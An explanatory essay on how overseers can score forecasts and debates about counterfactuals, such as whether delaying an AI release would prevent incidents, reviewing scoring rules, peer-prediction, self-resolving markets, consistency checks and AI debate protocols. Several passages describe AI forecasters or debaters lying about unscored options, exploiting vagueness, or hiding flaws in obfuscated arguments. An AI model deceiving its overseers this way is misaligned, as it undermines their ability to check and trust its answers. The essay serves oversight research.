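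For example, an overseer could pay the expert 2*ry* − *r*², where *r* is the chance he reports of avoiding an incident under his recommended option, and *y* is 1 if there is no incident and 0 if there is one. If the true chance is *p*, he expects the most by reporting *r* = *p*, and then earns *p*² on average. In the release example, he would average 0.80 for recommending a delay and 0.66 for recommending against one, so he recommends the safer option and reports its risk honestly. But nothing he says about the other option affects his payment, so the overseer gets good advice without learning how much the delay helped.

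Hudson adds that this approach requires the decision-maker to spell out what she wants, which is often difficult. It can also fail if the outcome changes her preferences or her ability to report them honestly, which might happen if an AI system could influence her.

Hudson's own proposal makes two or more forecasters compete. With two, each forecaster's reward is their own accuracy score minus their rival's, so the rewards add up to zero. A forecaster no longer gains by steering the decision towards a more predictable option, because that raises both accuracy scores equally. The decision-maker uses an *optimistic* rule, judging each option by its most favourable forecast and choosing the one that looks best.

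In Othman and Sandholm's example, the better option has a 50% chance of success and the worse one has a 25% chance. If the decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each option, a forecaster who claims that the better option has only a 20% chance achieves nothing, because his honest rival still says 50%. If he instead claims that the worse option has a 90% chance, the decision-maker takes it, and he expects to lose to his rival by (0.90 − 0.25)², or about 0.42. Hudson also proves that the decision-maker can average the forecasts instead, if there are two forecasters and the decision-maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition.

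These proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and that each one's strategy is the best response to the others'. Two copies of the same AI system might satisfy neither assumption. If both have the same mistaken belief about an option, both score zero and the competition does not expose the mistake. Hudson's experiments are somewhat encouraging, because training on the competitive score made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulative behavior that models had already learned. However, the experiments used a toy environment.

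The competition also only weakly protects the honesty of forecasts about the option the decision-maker rejects, because a forecaster gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth about it. But if his forecast is wrong enough, his rival can persuade the decision-maker to take that option by making it look better, and then benefit from the difference in accuracy.

Hudson can make honesty strictly better for every option by having the decision-maker choose an option the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one. If they all know the truth, they agree, and she never has to take a bad option. But real forecasters often disagree, and the rule could then commit her to an option they all consider terrible, merely because they differ slightly on how bad it is.

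### Options that nobody should try at random

Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who prefers faster programmers won't hire the slower one because of a random draw, and they call a promise to do so "simply not credible behavior." If forecasters expect the developer to ignore an unwelcome draw, they will treat that option as having no chance of being chosen and lose their reason to be honest. A public draw supervised by an outsider would make the promise more believable.

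For some options, keeping the promise would be worse than breaking it. If the tests have found a serious problem, a 5% chance of releasing anyway raises the risk of an incident by one percentage point. A developer might accept that if an incident means a few hours of downtime, but should not if an incident could kill many people or would put a dangerous model permanently beyond the developer's control. Better forecasts would do little to make up for that harm, and there might be no later decision in which to use them. Cutting the chance of release to 0.1% reduces the added risk to 0.02 percentage points, which may still be too high for a catastrophe, and multiplies the payments by 1,000.

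Random decisions are much easier to accept when they only delay releases. The developer can randomly delay some models it would have released, as in the version of Hanson's scheme above, and learn what delay does for models that seem ready. But the 3,400 models it held back would still never go out on schedule, so forecasts of what they would have done remain unscored. A forecaster who can tell which options the developer will never try can give dishonest forecasts about them without hurting his score, even if he is honest about the rest.

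## What can score an answer when no outcome ever will?

A developer who will never release a model with a known serious problem can't use a lottery to score forecasts of what such a release would have done. She has to judge them by something other than the outcome, such as other people's forecasts, the forecaster's own answers to related questions, or his record on questions that did resolve.

Some forecasts that do resolve also need a substitute for scoring by outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who wants to know how likely his firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. An adviser paid at the end of the quarter does best by always saying there is no risk, because he will be paid only if the firm survives. Anyone who forecasts a catastrophe faces the same incentive.

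### Paying forecasters to predict each other

The simplest substitute is to pay two people if they give the same answer. The weakness is that people then report what they expect everyone to know and withhold their expertise. Lehmann illustrates this with a picture of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognises the species will still write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know it.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method of the same name that relies on skilled forecasters to reduce this problem. The organiser recruits people with strong records, splits them into teams that don't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If a forecaster expects the other team to look hard for the truth, his best guess about that team's answer is also his best guess about the truth. Astral Codex Ten's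 *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the *Schelling point*, the one people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

The method also avoids a problem with conditional forecasts, which might link a mask mandate to more deaths only because governments tend to impose mandates when deaths are high. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately and nothing else changed, so their question is about the causal probability, P(Y | do(X)). They can ask this because the payment doesn't depend on whether the government acts.

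But the payment doesn't check whether forecasters answered that question. Suppose an overseer asks two teams how often incidents would occur if a rule delayed every release. In the invented example, the correct answer is 10.4%, but careless forecasters might report the conditional rate of 24.2%. With a squared penalty, one forecaster's score could be:

| Situation | Other team's median | His forecast | Penalty |
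|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is right | 10.4% | 10.4% | 0 |
| Everyone reports the misleading rate | 24.2% | 24.2% | 0 |
| Everyone says 50% to save effort | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Only he is right | 24.2% | 10.4% | 0.019 |

The only forecaster who loses anything is the one who gets the right answer when the other team doesn't.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the effort problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. If each expects the others to give one of these answers, none of them gains by giving a different one. But if everyone knows that Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie have to do it too in order to win.

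This solution assumes that everyone who does the work expects the others doing it to reach the same answer. Karger and colleagues call this a *common prior*. More generally, people have a common prior if they start with the same beliefs and differ only because they have seen different evidence. Two teams of AI safety experts who disagree about how models fail may not have one, however hard they work.

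A forecaster who has read an obscure article faces the same temptation as the lynx expert. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Large teams don't help when an engineer knows something confidential about a model, because nobody on the other team could find it.

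### What happened when people tried it

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. One randomly chosen group competed for $100 prizes by forecasting accurately. Another competed for the same prizes by matching the forecasts of 17 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. In a control group, the prizes went to people drawn at random.

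The researchers measured each person's squared error relative to the control group's, so lower scores are better. The median score was −0.53 for people paid for accuracy, −0.52 for people under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, people paid for accuracy did slightly better than those under reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

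Lehmann points out that this was an easier test than the method's intended use. Participants had to predict superforecasters' forecasts, which they could reasonably expect to be more accurate than their own, and the superforecasters were competing on accuracy. In a real application, each team would have to predict the forecasts of a similarly skilled team that was also trying to predict theirs.

In the second study, which had that form, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted in summer 2020 how many Americans would die of Covid under 11 policies and two combinations of them. The teams ranked the policies similarly by lives saved in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year.

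No outcome can confirm that figure, but the forecasters also predicted total deaths assuming no sudden change of policy, and those forecasts could be compared with events. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams' ranking of policies might still be right. But both teams used published epidemiological models and news reports, so they could have agreed because they had read the same things.

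Later research supports some of the forecasters' ranking. A study of European regions also found that banning only large gatherings did relatively little. But several other studies found weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, and the forecasters had considered these the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the studies covered looser orders than the strict one they had described. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they said the differences were small.

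*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes extending the method to scenarios decades away and to harder-to-measure skills, such as recognising which explanations other forecasters will find insightful.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) reduces the temptation to follow the majority. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted.

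Suppose an overseer asks many experts whether a delay would have prevented an incident. Before seeing any evidence, they all think there is a 50% chance that it would have. If the delay would have prevented the incident, 80% of experts will find evidence for "yes". If not, 60% will. Most experts say "yes" in either case, so the overseer can't learn the answer from a majority vote.

An expert who finds evidence for "yes" raises her estimate of how many others have found it, and predicts that 71% will say "yes". An expert who doesn't find any predicts 67%. The average prediction is therefore about 70% whatever the truth is:

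| | Delay would have prevented it | Delay would not have |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who say "yes" | 80% | 60% |
| Average predicted share | 70% | 70% |
| Score for "yes" | 0.13 | −0.15 |
| Score for "no" | −0.39 | 0.27 |

An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. (Prelec also rewards accurate predictions.) An expert with evidence for "yes" expects to score 0.01 by saying "yes" and −0.10 by saying "no". An expert without that evidence expects −0.06 for "yes" and 0.05 for "no". Both do best by answering honestly if the others do too.

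The experts would be paid the same if their evidence came from a rumour. Suppose an influential report blames some incidents on haste, whether or not a delay would have helped. If 80% of experts find evidence for "yes" when there is such a report and 60% when there isn't, the scores will show whether the report exists. They reflect whatever the experts' information has in common, even if that isn't the truth about the delay.

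The calculation also requires the experts to share a prior. An expert who thinks her colleagues greatly overestimate how many people will say "yes" should say "no" whatever she believes, because she expects "no" to be surprisingly common. Lehmann notes that people in published datasets often have very different priors. He also describes a survey of energy experts in which the truth serum gave high scores for predicting that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50%, but a negative score for predicting a rise between those ranges.

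People can coordinate in other ways too. Lehmann reviews an experiment on *peer prediction*, a related method, in which online workers repeatedly played a simple game. They soon learned to give matching false reports, which paid better than the truth, and were less honest than workers paid a fixed fee. The result may not carry over to difficult forecasts, because the game made it easy to coordinate on false reports and telling the truth required no research. Wang and Pfeiffer use peer agreement inside a decision market and penalise blind agreement using the peers' reports on earlier tasks.

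Most experiments on the truth serum tell people that honesty will maximise their score without explaining how the scoring works. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it generally makes people more honest. In one experiment, people said they would hypothetically donate 77% of their earnings. People told that the scoring rewarded honesty said 47%, close to the 44% that a third group donated when the money was real. But the announcement might have worked just as well even if nobody had calculated any scores. In another experiment by the same researchers, participants saw their scores without any such announcement and became better at spotting made-up names. This is better evidence for the scoring itself, and more relevant to AI systems, because training responds to the rewards a system actually receives.

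### Markets that resolve themselves

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) use the market's final forecast in place of the outcome. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending. The organiser pays the last few people a flat fee and everyone else according to how much they moved the forecast towards the final one.

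If the previous forecast was *p*, the new one is *q* and the final one is *r*, the payment is:

*r* × ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *r*) × ln[(1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)]

Someone who moves the forecast of an incident from 10% to 18.5% earns 0.033 if the market ends at 18.5%, and loses 0.028 if it ends at 10%. People who all repeat the opening forecast earn nothing, unlike in reciprocal scoring.

A trader might try to mislead the final forecaster, who sees his report. If she didn't see it, he might instead move his forecast towards what everyone already believed. Srinivasan and colleagues address both problems by having enough people with independent information report after him, so that his report has little influence on the final forecast. They prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

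The proof assumes that people share a common prior and that their information is independent given the true answer. A shared mistake violates the second assumption. Suppose everyone trusts the same faulty safety report, which raises the forecast from 10% to 50%, and the market ends there. The first person to use the report earns 0.51, about 15 times as much as the person who correctly moved the forecast to 18.5%.

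In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) considered using these markets to judge whether one claim is relevant to another. They concluded that the markets need a common prior to be truthful, but might still be useful without a guarantee of truthfulness.

Experimental evidence on self-resolving markets is limited. Lehmann describes one experiment in which people saw balls drawn from an urn and traded on the share that were black. Self-resolving markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but so many participants failed a comprehension test that they may not have known which type of market they were in. In a smaller experiment with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than ordinary ones, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance.

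### Checking one forecaster's answers against each other

An overseer with only one forecaster can check whether its answers are consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election. The overseer can tell that something is wrong without waiting for the result.

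One of their checks uses the rule P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(X and Y). Suppose a model says there is a 34% chance of a delay, a 24% chance of an incident given a delay, and a 15% chance of both. The first two answers imply that the third should be 8.2%. If the model had to trade at its own probabilities, someone could make a guaranteed profit, known as *arbitrage*:

| Trade | Delay and incident | Delay, no incident | No delay |
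|---|---|---|---|
| Sell one contract on "delay and incident" at 15 cents | −85.0 | +15.0 | +15.0 |
| Buy one contract on "incident, given delay" at 24 cents | +76.0 | −24.0 | 0 |
| Buy 0.24 of a contract on "delay" at 34 cents | +15.8 | +15.8 | −8.2 |
| Total profit in cents | +6.8 | +6.8 | +6.8 |

Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee this way in a market whose prices move with each trade. They ran ten kinds of consistency check on forecasters built on eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then measured how closely the forecasters' inconsistency correlated with their average squared error on questions that had resolved after their training data ended, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

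| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| The conditional rule above | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy well, but on the news questions, forecasters that did better on the check on opposites tended to be less accurate. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with forecasting error, so the combined checks were only a little more informative than general ability. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, left out those that did worse than guessing, and warn that later models may not show the same pattern.

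Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent by having it generate and answer related questions, then adjusting its answers to remove arbitrage. This improved its results on the checks they targeted, but not reliably on other checks or on real events. A model that answers 50% to every question passes the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, even though its answers carry no information. Training a model to pass consistency checks may therefore destroy the link between consistency and accuracy that made the checks useful.

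A causal claim can be wrong even when the forecasts behind it are perfectly consistent. In the release example, the conditional forecasts of 24.2% with a delay and 7.0% without one wrongly make delay look harmful, but they don't contradict each other or the 34% chance of a delay.

An overseer could add checks that involve interventions. Of all releases, 8.2% are ones that the developer delays and that lead to an incident. A rule that delayed every release would not change those cases, so the incident rate under that rule must be at least 8.2%. It can be at most 74.2%, if every release that the developer currently doesn't delay also led to an incident once delayed. A forecaster who says 5% therefore contradicts himself. But the range includes both the correct 10.4% and the misleading 24.2%.

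### Worlds that can run twice

An overseer needs an outcome to catch a mistake that everyone shares and states consistently. A simulated world can supply one even for a counterfactual. Its operators can save the simulation just before a decision, run it, then rerun it from that point with the other choice. IARPA, the research agency for the US intelligence services, used simulated games this way in its FOCUS programme to test counterfactual forecasting.

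If random events are the same in both runs, the operators see both potential outcomes for a single case. Many runs with different events give the chance of each outcome. An investigator could take 100 simulated incidents that followed undelayed releases, rerun each with a delay, and count how many no longer occurred. In the earlier example, even a perfect trial could only narrow the answer to between 44 and 100.

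However, a simulation's answer is true only of the simulation. *FUTURESIM* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) argues that games and economic simulations are imperfect guides to how societies develop, because a person designed their rules or a model generates their events. A forecaster may also do well by learning the game's quirks.

Goel and colleagues had AI agents read real news articles in the order they appeared and forecast 330 events from January to March 2026. The best agent, GPT 5.5, gave its highest probability to the right answer 25% of the time. Several others scored worse than they would have by making no predictions. The comparison is fair and realistic because every agent sees the same history and can't change it. For the same reason, the test can't show whether an agent can correctly predict what would have happened after a different decision.

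Randomised trials provide real outcomes and causal answers, but only for averages. A trial of release delays would show that a forecaster who reported the conditional rates instead of the causal effect was wrong, no matter how many colleagues had made the same mistake.

The markets on retested research claims showed that people can forecast experiments with some success. But predicting whether a known result will recur is probably easier than predicting the effect of a new policy, because the original study gives a strong clue. Researchers can test language models the same way, but the results must be unpublished or newer than the models' training data, since otherwise a model might reproduce results it was trained on.

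### Does skill carry over?

An overseer who trusts a forecaster because of the forecaster's record assumes that skill carries over to questions that never resolve. Some evidence suggests that it carries over between questions that do resolve. In the 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues, the superforecasters, chosen for their earlier records, had a better median score (−0.87) than ordinary participants paid for accuracy (−0.53). Effort may explain part of the difference, because the superforecasters typically spent more than two hours on the survey and the others about 40 minutes.

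The Covid forecasters also had strong records, some of them from FOCUS, but they still made a large error about total deaths. Skill can be uneven even across questions with similar time limits. Goel and colleagues compared GPT 5.5 with prices on the betting site Polymarket and found that the model sometimes moved ahead of the market, as with the Super Bowl, but did much worse than the market on the Grammys and a British constituency election.

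Lehmann reviews a study that scored tournament forecasters' resolved forecasts against outcomes and their unresolved ones against the crowd's consensus, then combined the two scores. The combined score predicted the forecasters' eventual accuracy better than the outcome scores alone, especially when few questions had resolved. But the consensus scores predicted accuracy extremely well in one tournament and barely at all in another. All of the questions eventually resolved, so the study can't show that the consensus is a good guide to questions that never resolve.

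*Choice-matching* pairs an unresolvable question with a related one that will resolve. Each person answers both, and is paid partly according to how well people who gave the same answer to the unresolvable question do on the other one. In Lehmann's example, someone who doubts that fusion will supply much energy by 2100 should say so, because her pay will then depend partly on the scores of other sceptics, whom she expects to make better forecasts about fusion milestones in 2030.

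This works only if people expect the two beliefs to go together, and a suitable pair of questions can be hard to find. Researchers in Warsaw paired people's willingness to pay for solar panels with their donations to reforestation. Only 54% of participants thought that people who would pay more for solar panels would also donate more to reforestation, and up to 25% thought the opposite. For AI releases, an overseer might pair "Would a delay have prevented this incident?" with a forecast of the next randomised delay.

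Questions about rejected options differ systematically from questions that resolve, because the developer rejected those options for a reason. An AI system that learned to recognise which questions nobody will score could neglect them without hurting its track record. The overseer should therefore at least avoid making the two kinds of question look different.

### What each method can detect

| | Laziness | Incoherence | Ignorance | Shared bias |
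|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with others | Yes, if the others do the work | Only if the others are coherent | Yes, if the others know more | No |
| Consistency checks | Sometimes, because careless answers often conflict | Yes, for the rules tested | Weakly, through its link with error | No, if the bias is consistent |
| Performance elsewhere | Yes, on questions the forecaster expects to be scored | Often, because it reduces accuracy | Yes, on the subjects tested | Yes, if the bias affects the test questions too |

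Shared bias matters most when an overseer relies on several copies of one AI system. The copies may agree because they learned from the same data, and training for consistency could keep each copy from contradicting itself without making its answers true. Simulations and trials can expose a shared mistake only if it also affects the cases they cover. For other cases, the overseer has to examine the reasons behind an answer, as a judge does in a debate.

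## Can debate settle what would have happened?

A debate can run even on a claim that will never resolve, because the judge weighs arguments. Irving and colleagues expect the honest side to win as long as the debaters can narrow any dispute to a point that the judge can check. When the claim is about what would have happened, the judge can check some of these points against records, but others are assumptions about cause and effect that the judge may be unable to check.

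### How narrowing a dispute exposes a lie

Irving and colleagues start with a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may struggle to compare two places she has never seen, but she can look up how long a passport takes. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change her mind. Feeling sure isn't enough to end it, because she may have felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

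Debate should favour the truth because a false conclusion must rest on a false premise or a bad inference. The honest debater points out the fault, and the dishonest debater has to defend it with further claims. That defence must contain a fault too. The disputed claim gets smaller each time, until the judge can see for herself that it is false.

Suppose, for example, that a debater claims incidents followed 900 of the developer's 3,400 delayed releases, when the true number is 824. The opponent asks for separate counts for each half of the list. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, so the opponent picks it and asks for that half to be split again. After at most 12 rounds, they disagree about a single release. The judge looks up whether an incident followed it, and so catches the lie by checking one record instead of 3,400.

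Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers. They also prove that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with little computing power can decide any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. The proof assumes that the judge gets the last step right. They say only experiments can show whether people judge well enough for debate to work.

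### A debate about delay

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a rule delaying every release would reduce incidents. She judges a debate between two AI systems and has the developer's records of the 10,000 releases in the invented example. One system argues that delays raise the risk, and the other that they lower it.

The anti-delay debater opens with the observed incident rates, which were 24.2% after delayed releases and 7.0% after the others. These figures are correct, so the pro-delay debater would gain nothing by disputing them.

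It argues instead that test results confound the comparison. The developer mostly delayed models in which tests had found a serious problem, and those models were more dangerous to begin with. Adjusted for test results, the developer's records imply an incident rate of 10.4% if a rule delays every model and 18.5% if it delays none.

The anti-delay debater can't fault the arithmetic, so it needs an objection to the reasoning. It has several:

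- There may be another confounder. Perhaps the developer skips the delay when a large customer is waiting, and models with large customers have more users and therefore more incidents.
- Perhaps work done during the delays created the problems that the tests found.
- "Delay" may be too vague, since a month spent repairing faults is a different policy from a month spent waiting.

The judge can do something about each objection, but she can't settle all of them by looking something up.

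| Where the dispute ends | Example | What the judge can do |
|---|---|---|
| A record | The tests found the problem a week before the developer ordered the delay | Look it up |
| A causal assumption | Nothing else influenced both the decision and the risk | Check some of its consequences |
| What stays fixed in the imagined alternative | Attackers would have kept to their original plans | Choose, and state the choice |

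Even when a dispute is only about records, the judge may not have time to read them all. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows how much a judge can learn from a few. In its example, a politician asks two economists whether past rises in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 rises, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which economist has more. Both can easily produce four good examples, so the politician can't tell from those alone who has more support.

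Heckett and Conitzer solve this by making the economists compete on an arbitrary standard that favours whoever has more to choose from. For example, the politician could rank every set of four examples at random and pick the economist who offers the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 sets and the other from only 70, so the right economist wins 99.8% of the time.

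The politician learns which side has more evidence of an association, but learns nothing about causes. The same method, applied to the developer's records, would probably show that more incidents followed delayed releases (824) than undelayed ones (465). The judge would be right about that but still not know whether delays cause incidents.

### One set of records, two verdicts

The claim that delays created the problems reverses the verdict without changing a single number in the records.

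| | Tests found the problem before the decision | Work during the delay created the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Incident rate if a rule delays every release | 10.4% | 24.2% |
| Incident rate if a rule delays none | 18.5% | 7.0% |
| Effect of delay | Lowers risk by 8.1 points | Raises risk by 17.2 points |

The middle column is the pro-delay debater's calculation. In the right-hand column, 79% of delayed models have a serious problem, compared with 5% of those that weren't delayed, because the extra work introduces faults. Those faults are part of the delay's effect, so comparing only models with the same test result would hide them, just as conditioning on whether engineers repaired a fault would hide a benefit. If nothing else links the decision to the risk, the conditional rates in this column are also the causal ones.

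Both stories produce the same four groups of releases with the same number of incidents in each, so rechecking the counts won't help, but checking the dates might. If the test reports are older than the orders to delay, the delays can't have caused the findings, and the anti-delay debater loses this point. The debate has worked as Irving and colleagues intended, by turning a dispute about causes into one about the date on a document.

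Dates are less helpful if the reports came after the orders. In that case, the findings can't have prompted the delays, but the faults might already have existed, and the engineers might have suspected them.

Now suppose the developer runs no formal tests. Engineers discuss each model informally and delay the ones that worry them, without recording why. The judge has only the totals for delayed and undelayed releases. The pro-delay debater says that the engineers' worries tracked real faults as closely as the test results did in the original example, so the causal rates are still 10.4% and 18.5%. The anti-delay debater says that the worries were unrelated to risk, in which case the causal rates would be 24.2% and 7.0%.

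The totals fit both accounts. Without assumptions about what would have happened under the options the developer rejected, the incident rate could be anywhere from 8.2% to 74.2% if a rule delayed every release, and from 4.7% to 38.7% if it delayed none. Delaying every release instead of none could lower the rate by about 30 percentage points or raise it by about 70. A range calculated this way always includes zero, however many releases there are. Without further assumptions, records of what people chose and what followed can't show whether the choice helped on average.

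A resourceful debater might still find cases where something other than the engineers' judgment caused a delay. If a power failure had forced the developer to delay 200 models, for example, the incident rate among those models would be strong evidence. The pro-delay debater has a good reason to search for such cases, while an overseer working alone might never think to. But if none exist, the honest debater has no decisive way to expose a liar, and each debater might sincerely believe its own account.

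### Would this incident have happened anyway?

Questions about a single release are harder still, since even a perfect trial usually leaves a range of possible answers. Suppose an attacker exploited a flaw three weeks after a release, and the overseer asks whether delaying the release by a month would have prevented the attack. It would have if the attacker had kept to his original date, because there would have been no model to attack, but he might instead have adapted by waiting a month and attacking then.

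Records may show what the attacker did, and perhaps what he intended, but which of his plans the overseer should hold fixed depends on why she is asking. If she is choosing a policy on delays, she should assume attackers would respond as they would in practice. If she wants to know whether this attack, as planned, depended on the release date, she should hold the plan fixed.

Debate can at least reveal that a question has more than one reading. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about physics problems that they ran between people at OpenAI in 2019. While preparing dishonest arguments, they found that several promising questions were underspecified and that someone could reasonably argue for a different answer. They tried to choose problems with one clearly right answer, but a question about a rejected option will often be underspecified until someone adds detail.

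Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters exploited vagueness by claiming to have meant whatever suited the part of the argument under attack. In a debate about delay, for example, "delay" could mean a month of repairs when the topic is safety and a month of waiting when the topic is cost. The researchers' remedy was *cross-examination*. Because AI systems are easy to copy, a debater can put the same question to separate copies of its opponent, which can't communicate, and show the judge any inconsistent answers.

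The debaters could also settle the matter by describing, week by week, what would have happened after a delay. Irving and colleagues show how to check a long simulation by repeatedly halving it, as with the count of incidents, until the two sides disagree about a single step. They point out that this works only if each step has one possible result. When chance is involved, a dishonest debater can choose events that are each believable but very unlikely together. A story with 12 weekly events, each with an independent 50% chance, has a probability of about 1 in 4,000, yet the judge would find nothing wrong with any one week.

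An honest debater could reply with an equally believable story that ends differently, which would show that a single story can't answer the question. But a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a story that was typical, and Irving and colleagues leave this problem open.

### What a verdict would mean

At the least, we can hope that debate about a counterfactual will catch false records and overlooked confounders. Counting the incidents showed that a total was false, and in the debate about delay, a debater raised a confounder, so the judge didn't have to think of it herself. This is useful even when the counterfactual stays unresolved, because an overseer who has heard both sides knows which assumption the answer depends on.

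A more ambitious hope is that a debate's verdict is true. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show to rely on that. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The developer first has to show that a short debate gives nearly the same result as an impossibly long one, in which judges consider every argument and counterargument. It then has to show that the long debate would reach the truth.

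A short debate might show, with little effort, what judges would conclude about the engineers' undocumented worries if they had heard every possible argument. But if the evidence doesn't settle the matter, those judges could only guess, and the debate would reproduce their guess.

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where verdicts can be checked against correct answers, but warn that success there may not carry over to fields where nobody can check. They worry mainly about systematic mistakes, because judges' random mistakes should cancel out over the course of training. A widespread belief that caution is always worthwhile would produce systematic mistakes about delays that a test in mathematics would not reveal. Their safety case also covers only settings where a few wrong answers can't cause a disaster, which may not be true of advice on releasing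 a powerful model.

An overseer can avoid forcing a guess by allowing a third verdict, "undetermined". Irving and colleagues would reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it can justify doing so. For a causal question, it can present two accounts that fit every agreed record but give opposite answers, like the two accounts of the engineers' worries. The judge can check the arithmetic of both. The opponent can respond only by finding a record that rules one of them out, or a reason to think it far-fetched. So a judge can check whether the records leave the question open, even when it can't check an answer to the question.

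However, a debater can always construct such a pair of accounts from records of people's own choices. Irving and colleagues note that debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that we can never know anything. The overseer would notice if debaters always pleaded ignorance, but she might not notice a particular case where they should have and didn't.

Debate would work better if debaters had to say how strong the unrecorded influence would need to be. Incidents are 3.4 times as common after delayed releases as after the others. If delay had no effect and a single hidden fault explained the whole difference, that fault would have to be at least 3.4 times as common among delayed models as among the others, because even if it caused every incident, the ratio of incident rates could not exceed the ratio of fault rates. The judge can then ask whether the engineers were good enough at spotting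 faults to produce such a gap. If they were little better than chance, the pro-delay account becomes hard to believe. If nobody knows how good they were and the answer would change the verdict, the right result is "undetermined".

### Stable and unstable arguments

A debate can also fail because of an *obfuscated argument*, one that both sides know is wrong but in which nobody can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them would take far too long. A dishonest debater says it has none, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that the claim is false for at least one range but can't tell which one to challenge.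 A debater could make an obfuscated argument about a delay by listing hundreds of ways an attacker might have got in and claiming that each was closed.

Prover-estimator debate gives the debaters different jobs. A *prover* divides its claim into smaller ones, and an *estimator* says how likely each is to be true. The prover earns points by identifying an estimate that is too high or too low, and the debate then continues on that claim. If one of 100 ranges contains a factor and nobody knows which, the estimator gives each range a 99% chance of being empty. The prover can't reliably find an estimate far from the truth, so it earns almost nothing by obfuscating.

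But an estimator can also use many small doubts to defeat a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if its argument is *stable*. Suppose each supporting claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong. The argument is stable if the chance of a wrong conclusion is then at most ρ × ε for some modest number ρ, however the errors coincide. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because it defined stability differently, and three of them corrected it.

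Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with a majority of studies that find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies find it effective, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a majority of 50 papers out of 99, which a single mistake would overturn, so ρ is 50.

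In Li and colleagues' protocol, a debater can win by showing that its opponent's argument is too sensitive to individual claims. Otherwise, it picks a supporting claim at random, using probabilities suited to the argument, and the debate continues on that claim. If the original conclusion is false, the debater has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false claim each time. The chance of doing so in all three rounds of a three-round debate is at least 1 in 64 when ρ is 4, but could be as low as 1 in 125,000 when ρ is 50. Repeating the debate would soon expose a liar when ρ is 4, but not when ρ is 50. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy under this protocol, whatever the other does, and on every question rather than only on average.

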